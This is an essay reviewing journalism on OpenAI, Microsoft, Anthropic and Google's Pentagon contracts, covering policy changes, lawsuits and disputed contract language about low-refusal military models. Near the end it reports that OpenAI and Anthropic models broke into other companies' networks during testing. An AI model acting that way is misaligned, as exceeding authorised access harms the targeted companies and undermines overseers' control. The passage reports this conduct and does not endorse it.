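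Biddle's test case was a remark by Phillip Chudoba, an official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyzes maps and satellite pictures for the military and the spy agencies. Chudoba told a conference in March 2023 that he expected "ChatGPT sort of stuff" to help predict things that human analysts hadn't thought of. Biddle asked OpenAI how it would enforce its ban in this case. The chief executive, Sam Altman, referred him to a spokesperson, Alex Beck, who sent a link to the policy and declined to say more.

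Chudoba was describing a hope rather than a contract, so OpenAI had no violation to punish. But Biddle had asked how the rule worked, and a link to the rule did not answer that question. Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, told him the episode showed "the weakness of leaving it to companies to police themselves".

Eight months later the ban was gone. OpenAI rewrote its policy page on January 10, 2024, and Biddle reported that week on what was missing, in The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for "Military and Warfare"*. The relevant wording changed as follows:

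| | Before January 10, 2024 | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General rule | No "activity that has high risk of physical harm" | Don't "use our service to harm yourself or others" |
| Weapons | Bans "weapons development" | Gives "develop or use weapons" as an example of harm |
| Military | Bans "military and warfare" | No mention |

Suppose an army supply officer asks ChatGPT to sort a backlog of artillery shell orders by urgency. The old policy forbids this because the work is military, whether or not it hurts anyone. Under the new policy, someone has to judge whether it does. The request may well be allowed, since the officer isn't developing or firing a weapon and sorting a list injures nobody, even though it helps the shells reach the guns sooner. Biddle gave processing procurement orders and writing code as examples of such "killing-adjacent" tasks.

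OpenAI's spokesperson Niko Felix told Biddle that the company had wanted universal principles that were easy to remember, and that "Don't harm others" was broad but easily grasped. Felix would not say whether the rule against harm covered all military use. In a second email, which Biddle added to the article on January 16, Felix said that OpenAI wanted to pursue some national security work and was planning cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. In a fuller version of the statement, published by Army Technology, OpenAI said the tools were meant to secure open-source software that critical infrastructure depends on, and that it had not been clear whether its old policy allowed such work.

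OpenAI chose a good example in DARPA, since few people would object to safer software for power stations. But the example doesn't explain the whole change, because OpenAI could have made an exception for defensive cybersecurity and kept the rest of the ban. The claim that the old rule was unclear is also hard to reconcile with how Anna Makanju, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, described it that same week. She called it "essentially a blanket prohibition on military" in a Bloomberg interview quoted by PYMNTS.

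The experts Biddle consulted all thought OpenAI had weakened its position, though for somewhat different reasons. Heidy Khlaaf, then at the cybersecurity firm Trail of Bits, had written a 2022 paper with OpenAI researchers that warned about military use. She thought the new policy put legality ahead of safety, and noted that much of warfare is lawful. Later events support her reading. By early 2026 the Pentagon was asking OpenAI for "all lawful uses," according to *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT* (Albergotti, 2026). Khlaaf also feared that models that make things up would cause more civilian deaths.

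Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology at Lancaster University, focused on the change from "military" to "weapons". She thought it left room for OpenAI to support the command systems around a weapon while claiming to have nothing to do with the weapon itself, a claim she considered disingenuous. Myers West found the new language vague, asked how OpenAI would enforce it, and noted that the change came while AI was being used to choose targets in the war in Gaza.

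Biddle conceded that nothing OpenAI then offered could plausibly be used to kill someone directly. ChatGPT, he wrote, "can't maneuver a drone or fire a missile". But he argued that an army exists to be able to kill, so anything that makes it run better contributes to that. This is true, but it applies equally to a company that sells the army spreadsheet software. The story is stronger when it focuses on the broken promise, because OpenAI, unlike spreadsheet companies, had said it would stay out of military work.

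"Quietly" in the headline is fair. OpenAI recorded the rewrite in a public changelog, but the entry, which still appears in a later copy of its *Usage policies* (2025), says only that the update made the policies clearer and gave "more service-specific guidance". Engadget's *OpenAI's policy no longer explicitly bans the use of its technology* and The Washington Times (2024) both credited The Intercept with noticing the change first. By the following Tuesday, Makanju was answering questions about it at the World Economic Forum in Davos. She said OpenAI had also held early talks with the government about preventing suicide among veterans, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Ends Military Ban for Cybersecurity, Veteran Projects* (2024) reports. Semafor called the new position "a dramatic change" and noted alarm among AI safety advocates.

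### The Microsoft route

Microsoft, which had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, also sold OpenAI's models through its own cloud service, Azure. Biddle's next story came from a slide in a presentation Microsoft gave at a Pentagon training seminar in October 2023, when OpenAI's ban was still in force. Poulson had found the slide on the public website of a Pentagon consultancy.

The Intercept's *Microsoft Pitched OpenAI's DALL-E as Battlefield Tool for U.S. Military* (2024) focuses on a single bullet point on a slide, which proposed using DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, to make pictures for training "battle management systems". These programs give commanders an overview of a battle and help them direct artillery, airstrikes and troops. The slide gave no further detail. Biddle took it to mean that DALL-E could produce large numbers of fake aerial photographs of, say, tank columns, to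 train military software to recognize real ones. That is plausible, since the bullet point came under a heading about computer vision. Khlaaf doubted it would work, because image generators of the time couldn't reliably draw hands with the right number of fingers.

The slide proved that Microsoft had made an offer. Microsoft said that the military had not taken it up and that the slide showed "potential use cases", although the slide labeled them "common". OpenAI's spokesperson, Liz Bourgeous, said the company had no part in the pitch and no evidence that anyone had used its models in this way. Gizmodo, where Biddle used to work, covered the story in *Microsoft Pitched the US Military on Using Azure OpenAI's DALL-E for Battle*.

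Microsoft also told Biddle that if the Pentagon used an OpenAI tool through a Microsoft contract, Microsoft's usage policies would apply. In *'Your AI is Your Rifle'*, Poulson accused Microsoft of pitching violations of OpenAI's ban, but by Microsoft's account the ban did not cover its customers. Microsoft had been selling GPT-4, the model behind ChatGPT, to defense customers since June 2023. If Microsoft's account is right, the military could get around OpenAI's rule for seven months before OpenAI deleted it, and the deletion changed less in practice than the January headline suggested.

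Evidence of a purchase followed in October 2024. The Intercept's *U.S. Military Makes First Confirmed OpenAI Purchase for War-Fighting Forces* (2024) is based on a document dated September 30 from US Africa Command (AFRICOM), which runs American military operations across most of Africa. AFRICOM used the document to justify buying Azure directly from Microsoft without considering other sellers. It listed OpenAI's tools among the "unique features" that made Azure essential, and mentioned search, language processing and data analysis. The Pentagon's information systems agency approved the request. The exact price was redacted, but it was under $15 million and covered the whole cloud service, so the amount spent on OpenAI's tools is unknown.

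OpenAI replied that it had no partnership with AFRICOM and referred questions to Microsoft, which did not immediately respond. The reply was probably accurate, and it shows how little OpenAI had to answer for when another company made the sale. Khlaaf, by then at AI Now, called AFRICOM's reliance on such error-prone tools "extremely alarming".

The document contains almost nothing about what AFRICOM planned to do with OpenAI's tools, and the article makes up for this with a long account of coups by American-trained officers and a drone strike that killed civilians. Those are good reasons to worry about AFRICOM, but the strike took place in 2018, years before ChatGPT existed. The closest evidence of actual use in these stories comes from January, when Biddle looked through custom versions of ChatGPT and found signs that US military personnel were using them to speed up paperwork.

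### The Intercept's lawsuit

In February 2024, the month after the policy story, The Intercept sued OpenAI and Microsoft for using its journalism to train ChatGPT without permission. Biddle has continued to cover OpenAI. He disclosed the suit in the DALL-E story and was still doing so in May 2026. The disclosure also appears in the AFRICOM article and in The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026). Readers may discount the later stories a little because of the suit, but his first two about OpenAI's military ban came before it.

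In November 2024, Judge Jed Rakoff dismissed all of The Intercept's claims against Microsoft and one of its claims against OpenAI. In *Opinion and Order*, Rakoff (2025) let only one claim proceed, under section 1202(b)(1) of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. Nieman Lab's *Core copyright violation claim moves ahead in The Intercept's lawsuit against OpenAI* explains that this 1998 law forbids removing the author's name, title or terms of use from a digital work. The Intercept alleges that OpenAI did this when it added Intercept articles to its training data.

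Another judge in the same court, Colleen McMahon, had thrown out a similar suit by the news site Raw Story that month. She held that the publisher had no standing to sue, the opposite of Rakoff's conclusion, as the law firm Loeb & Loeb (2025) pointed out. On December 4, 2026, an appeals court revived the suit, finding that Raw Story had plausibly established standing. Raw Story (2026) called this a major victory but acknowledged that the court had not ruled on the merits. The ruling should also help The Intercept, because it makes the same objection to The Intercept's claim harder to raise.

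The Intercept's case is now before Judge Sidney Stein, along with cases brought by the New York Times and other publishers. In September 2026 OpenAI asked Stein to rule in its favor without a trial. OpenAI's *Defendants' Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) argues that training on news articles is fair use, meaning a use that needs no permission, and that the claims about removed author information fail as a matter of law. It cites an analysis by The Intercept's own side that put ChatGPT's rate of repeating Intercept articles word for word at 0.000002 percent. That rate is a good reason to doubt that people use ChatGPT to read old Intercept stories for free, but it has much less to do with whether OpenAI removed the bylines before training.

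The publishers answered in October that OpenAI had designed its text-extraction software to remove this information, according to PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026). The Trump administration has sided with OpenAI. The Justice Department told the court that restricting OpenAI's access to such material could hold back science and American leadership in AI, Hurowitz (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Tells Court*. As of November 11, Stein had accepted 56 briefs from outside parties but had not yet ruled, according to Hendrix (2026) in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*.

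## AI companies and the Pentagon in 2025 and 2026

In July 2025, eighteen months after OpenAI dropped its ban on military work, the Pentagon signed contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's company xAI to build prototype AI tools. A dispute began over the next step, putting the companies' large language models on classified networks. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wanted the new contract to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon would accept no restrictions.

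On February 27, 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to phase out Anthropic's products within six months, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a "supply chain risk", a label that shuts a company out of military contracts. According to Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use*, a guest post by anonymous readers, no US company had received the label before. A few hours later, OpenAI had a deal to take Anthropic's place.

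Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had designated it under two laws. ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reports that a federal judge in California ruled for the company in late August. On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority on the "deeply sobering prospect" of an overly constrained model shutting down in the middle of an operation. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought the law was aimed at suppliers who might sabotage a product, not at contractors that openly enforce their own terms.

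On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse wrote on November 20 that the court probably would (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). Constantin reports that by September the Pentagon had already moved about 90% of its classified AI work to other companies (*Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, 2026).

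### OpenAI's assurances

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that the Pentagon had agreed to prohibit domestic mass surveillance and to keep humans responsible for the use of force. Anthropic had just lost its Pentagon business over roughly the same terms. Biddle wanted to know how OpenAI had secured them. In *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings*, published in The Intercept on March 8, 2026, he reported that nobody would show him the contract. OpenAI's spokesperson, Kate Waters, sent him links to Altman's earlier statements, and the Pentagon did not respond.

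OpenAI had released only excerpts. After days of criticism, Altman conceded that the first agreement looked "opportunistic and sloppy", as the digital rights group EFF recounts. He published added wording under which the AI system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of Americans.

Biddle objected to the word "intentionally". When the NSA collects foreigners' messages in bulk, it also collects Americans' messages, which the government calls "incidental" and considers legal. In March 2013 the director of national intelligence, James Clapper, told the Senate that the NSA did "not wittingly" collect data on millions of Americans. A few months later, Snowden's files showed that it did so routinely. A ban on intentional surveillance could still allow such collection.

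Another added clause, which is harder to dismiss, bars "deliberate" tracking of Americans, including with personal data bought from commercial sellers. Biddle complained that "deliberate" was another loophole and that the contract excerpt didn't define "tracking" or "surveillance". The missing definitions are a real problem, but "deliberate" should still cover purchases of people's location data, since an agency can hardly make them by accident.

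Biddle's best finding was about the Pentagon's purchases of commercial data. Katrina Mulligan, OpenAI's head of national security, had told a worried questioner that the Pentagon had "no legal authority" to obtain or analyze such data at scale. But a declassified 2022 intelligence report described the Pentagon doing this, and the Pentagon had told Senator Ron Wyden that its lawyers approved of buying Americans' phone location data without a warrant. Mulligan's basic error mattered because OpenAI was asking the public to trust its understanding of its Pentagon contract.

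Several of the critics in the article had ties to Anthropic. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, said he did not believe Altman's suggestion that the contract excluded the NSA. Carson had co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds, a fact The Intercept added to the article four days after publication. Todor Markov, whom Biddle quoted calling Altman a "person of low integrity", had left OpenAI for Anthropic, as the article disclosed. Alan Rozenshtein, a former Justice Department lawyer who called OpenAI's secrecy "bizarre", filed a brief supporting Anthropic five days later, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. These ties are a reason to give less weight to the critics' guesses about what OpenAI had signed, though they don't make the critics wrong about the wording, which anyone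 can read.

An OpenAI employee defended the deal in Windows on Theory's *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* (2026). The contract let OpenAI run its own safeguards on the model and place its own engineers with the military. The employee admitted that no safeguard is perfect, but argued that stopping *mass* surveillance doesn't require a perfect one, presumably because spying on millions of people takes many requests and a filter that catches only some of them would still get in the way. This is a good argument as long as OpenAI controls the filter. Constantin reports that a presidential memo in June barred vendors from modifying or degrading, without the government's approval, a model that the military depends on. That may make it harder for OpenAI to tighten its safeguards later.

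### The 2025 contracts

The Intercept obtained part of the paperwork by suing under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone request federal records and sue if an agency withholds them. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit law group, helped with the suit, which produced more than 400 pages, many of them heavily redacted. The Intercept published two stories based on them on September 8, 2026.

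The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* covers the Pentagon's July 2025 agreements with all four companies and later amendments. Each contract had a $200 million ceiling, so the Pentagon may have paid less. The companies agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making", for uses ranging from logistics to intelligence and "warfighting".

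They also agreed to do a good deal besides supplying software:

- The Pentagon could give the companies test data, briefings on its missions and threats, and its plans for adopting AI. They would comment on those plans and brief officials on what their current and future models could do.
- Their engineers and policy staff would join the military in tabletop exercises, which are simulations of real situations.
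- Google would lead seminars on "responsible AI" and inform the Pentagon about its adversaries' AI tactics.
- All four would forecast the risks of coming models, so that the Pentagon could avoid "strategic surprise".

Later amendments added more products to the list, but the government blacked out the descriptions.

Sophia Goodfriend, who studies military AI at the University of Cambridge, told The Intercept that this appeared to be the first explicit account of how closely the companies and the Pentagon work together. That seems right. She also said that engineers were working "in lockstep" with the military on systems for surveillance, targeting and killing, and that the companies had drawn red lines long after signing contracts to build "autonomous systems". This goes beyond the published wording, under which the companies would refine their models for problems "in areas such as" intelligence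 analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems. Autonomous systems could include driverless supply trucks as well as armed drones. Still, Anthropic also signed this language, and it would be useful to know what the company thought it meant.

Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a critic of OpenAI's military work since 2024, objected to the risk forecasts. She said that companies have a conflict of interest when they assess the dangers of their own products, and that the forecasts they had published so far contained little evidence. She preferred independent assessors. The Pentagon could hire them too, but it would still need the companies to tell it what they are about to release.

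The documents support part of what OpenAI claimed in March. An amendment dated February 27 provides for OpenAI engineers to work inside the military, including at combatant commands, the headquarters that run American wars. The government redacted the amendment's entire "System Oversight" section. The Intercept noted that the papers it received on Google and xAI contain no such section, but that comparison means little for now because the government had not yet handed over those companies' agreements for classified networks.

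Anthropic, Google and xAI did not comment. OpenAI's spokesperson, Nate Evans, said the signed agreement prohibits using its technology for mass domestic surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons, or for "high-stakes automated decisions". OpenAI (2026) had listed the same three limits in a June statement published by Amnesty International. The Intercept had a copyright suit against OpenAI. LASST's president, Tyler Whitmer, had also challenged the company, campaigning to hold it to its charitable mission, as the Berkman Klein Center notes.

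### "Minimal refusal rates"

In the other September story, The Intercept found that OpenAI was to test and refine "OpenAI Mission Models" under a version of its contract numbered P00003. The contract defined these as models for national security that "have minimal refusal rates". A model's refusal rate is the share of requests that it declines to carry out. Ordinary ChatGPT, for example, refuses to rank targets for a drone strike.

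On February 6, OpenAI and the government signed a separate document recording OpenAI's acceptance of P00003. Together, the two documents seem to show that OpenAI had agreed to supply a model that would rarely refuse requests.

OpenAI denied this. Evans said the company had "never agreed" to such language and that The Intercept appeared to have an earlier Pentagon draft. He said OpenAI rejected the phrase, the Pentagon removed it, and the signed contract does not contain it.

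The Intercept had reasons to doubt this. It had requested only final, executed contracts and told the Pentagon to leave out drafts, and none of the pages it received was marked as a draft. When The Intercept asked the Justice Department lawyer defending the Pentagon in the suit, the lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told the publication to disregard the confirmation because the Pentagon needed more time to look into the matter.

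Then Trevor Tiedeman, an assistant to the Pentagon's research chief, got in touch to suggest that there might be "some stray voltage or wires crossing". He promised a full account of how the document had got out, then stopped replying. Days later the government's lawyer said that the document "was not the final version" and that the correct one would follow, but didn't say when. A Pentagon spokesman, Jacob Bliss, finally said that the phrase "does not appear in any active Department of War contract with OpenAI".

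The word "active" makes this denial narrower than OpenAI's. If the phrase had been in force from February 6 until the new agreement of February 27, Bliss's statement would still be true, but Evans's would not. The February 27 agreement has a section on mission models under the same heading, but the government redacted that section's text.

The headline claims only that the Pentagon *asked* for such a model, and it holds up well because OpenAI itself says the Pentagon proposed the language. The request also fits the Pentagon's argument in the Anthropic case, where it worried about models that refuse instructions during an operation. There is no proof that OpenAI ever accepted the language. The February 6 signatures show that the company agreed to something called P00003, but not which text had that number that day. Government offices do send out the wrong version of a file, and OpenAI would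 be taking a strange risk by issuing a flat denial that the signed contract could contradict. But OpenAI and the Pentagon could have settled the question by releasing the correct page, and neither gave it to The Intercept.

It is also unclear what the phrase would have meant in practice, because the document does not specify which requests the Pentagon had in mind. Khlaaf thought it likely meant "little or no safeguards". It might, but an intelligence analyst who asks for a summary of a report on nerve gas would also want a model that doesn't refuse. Still, a very low refusal rate would be hard to reconcile with OpenAI's assurance that its own safeguards would enforce its red lines.

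### Biddle's view of AI risk

In late April 2026, Musk testified in his lawsuit against OpenAI that AI "could kill us all". He had co-founded the company in 2015 and was accusing it of betraying its original purpose as a nonprofit. Biddle responded on May 1 in The Intercept with *Musk Warns of Killer AI* (2026). He argues that talk of future extinction obscures the killing that AI already assists. The feared future depends on "artificial general intelligence", which he describes as an ill-defined form of superior machine reasoning that "may never come to pass". He also suspects people in AI safety of using the warnings to boast about the technology's power.

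Biddle has good evidence about the present. The Washington Post reported that in the US war against Iran, Claude "suggested hundreds of targets", supplied coordinates and ranked them by importance. In the week of Musk's testimony, Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its models on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose", according to The Information. Google had sworn off such work after the Project Maven revolt of 2018. Its spokesperson, Kate Dreyer, did not answer Biddle's questions about the contract's wording and talked about logistics, cybersecurity and translation instead. The headline's "AI That Kills" is too strong for a system that proposed targets to people. But those people may have had little time to check hundreds of proposals, and Anthropic wasn't in a position to check them either. When Bloomberg News asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether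 the company's tools had played a part in an airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he said he did not know.

Biddle is less convincing about the future. Almost any forecast "may never come to pass", and he offers no reason to think this one unlikely. He also describes the worry as one about "sentient killer machines", but it requires only a very capable system that does things its makers did not want and can't easily stop. The system doesn't have to be conscious, and nobody has to agree on what general intelligence is. Models have quickly become more capable, and by September The Intercept itself was reporting disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic that their models had broken into other companies' networks during testing. That is far from extinction, but it is the kind of behavior that people who worry about extinction have been warning about. If they are right about where it leads,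 nobody will be able to fix the problem afterward, so even a fairly small chance that they are right would justify working on it now.

The two concerns can compete, because officials and reporters have limited time. Khlaaf made a version of this complaint about the companies' risk forecasts, which she said favored an AI arms race and "speculative 'existential' risks", both of which suit the companies. Bloomberg Government's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) notes that critics have long accused Anthropic in particular of "doom marketing". The accusation may be fair, but it is weak evidence against the warnings, since a company can profit from a true warning as easily as from a false one.

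Among opponents of the military deals, concern about military use overlaps with concern about the risks of advanced AI. Biddle's article ends with Alex Turner, a Google DeepMind researcher who called Google's classified contract "shameful". Turner works on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend, and is known for research on why such systems might seek power. The Intercept might not have its contract documents without LASST, which describes its main focus as catastrophic risks from advanced AI and biotechnology. Dozens of scientists and researchers at OpenAI and Google backed Anthropic in court, pointing to the unreliability of existing systems, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sues US Government Over Supply Chain Risk Label*.

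Anthropic is an awkward case for Biddle because it warns about catastrophe more than most of its competitors, yet it lost its Pentagon business over two limits on present-day use. Biddle called this "the smallest of opposition". The limits were narrow, and Amodei wrote that Anthropic had "much more in common" with the Pentagon than differences. But Anthropic estimates that they cost it billions of dollars in business.

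Amodei's reason for worrying about surveillance also connects present concerns about AI with future ones. Platformer quotes him arguing that today's autocracies need people to carry out their orders, and there are limits to how inhumane people are willing to be, whereas an autocracy that used AI would have no such limits. Anyone persuaded by this should be alarmed by a request for a military model with minimal refusal rates. So should anyone who, like Biddle, thinks the killing AI already assists is the more important concern.

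### Anthropic's investors

The dispute with the Pentagon made Anthropic look principled, and in June The Intercept challenged that reputation. The company had published a policy paper in May arguing that democracies must stay ahead of authoritarian governments in AI, above all China's. The Intercept's *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI* (2026) pointed out that the paper didn't mention an authoritarian government's stake in Anthropic. MGX, an investment fund controlled by Abu Dhabi's royal family, had joined Anthropic's $30 billion funding round in February and its $65 billion round in May.

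The United Arab Emirates, whose capital is Abu Dhabi, has no free press, political parties or open elections. MGX's chair, Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is also Abu Dhabi's intelligence chief, and news reports and academic research have linked him to the hacking of dissidents' phones. Internet records showed that MGX and G42, an AI firm he also chairs, had set up their servers so that staff could use Anthropic's tools, but such records can't show what the staff did with the tools.

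The article conceded that MGX's stake was probably small and its influence limited. Anthropic declined to comment and MGX did not respond. Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah who broadly supports Anthropic's position on chip exports to China, told The Intercept that the investment made the company's case against authoritarianism look more cynical than sincere.

One possible defense is that Anthropic wants to keep advanced chips and the lead in AI away from authoritarian states, and a small shareholder gets neither. But Amodei's stated concerns go beyond China, which weakens this defense. In 2024 he wrote that democracies should set the terms for powerful AI partly to prevent human rights abuses inside authoritarian countries. In a 2025 memo to staff about taking Gulf money, which Wired obtained, he accepted that doing so would benefit "dictators" and give them "some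 soft power" over the company, and he dismissed the likely accusation of hypocrisy as a "Comms Headache". He wrote that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was "a pretty difficult principle to run a business on".
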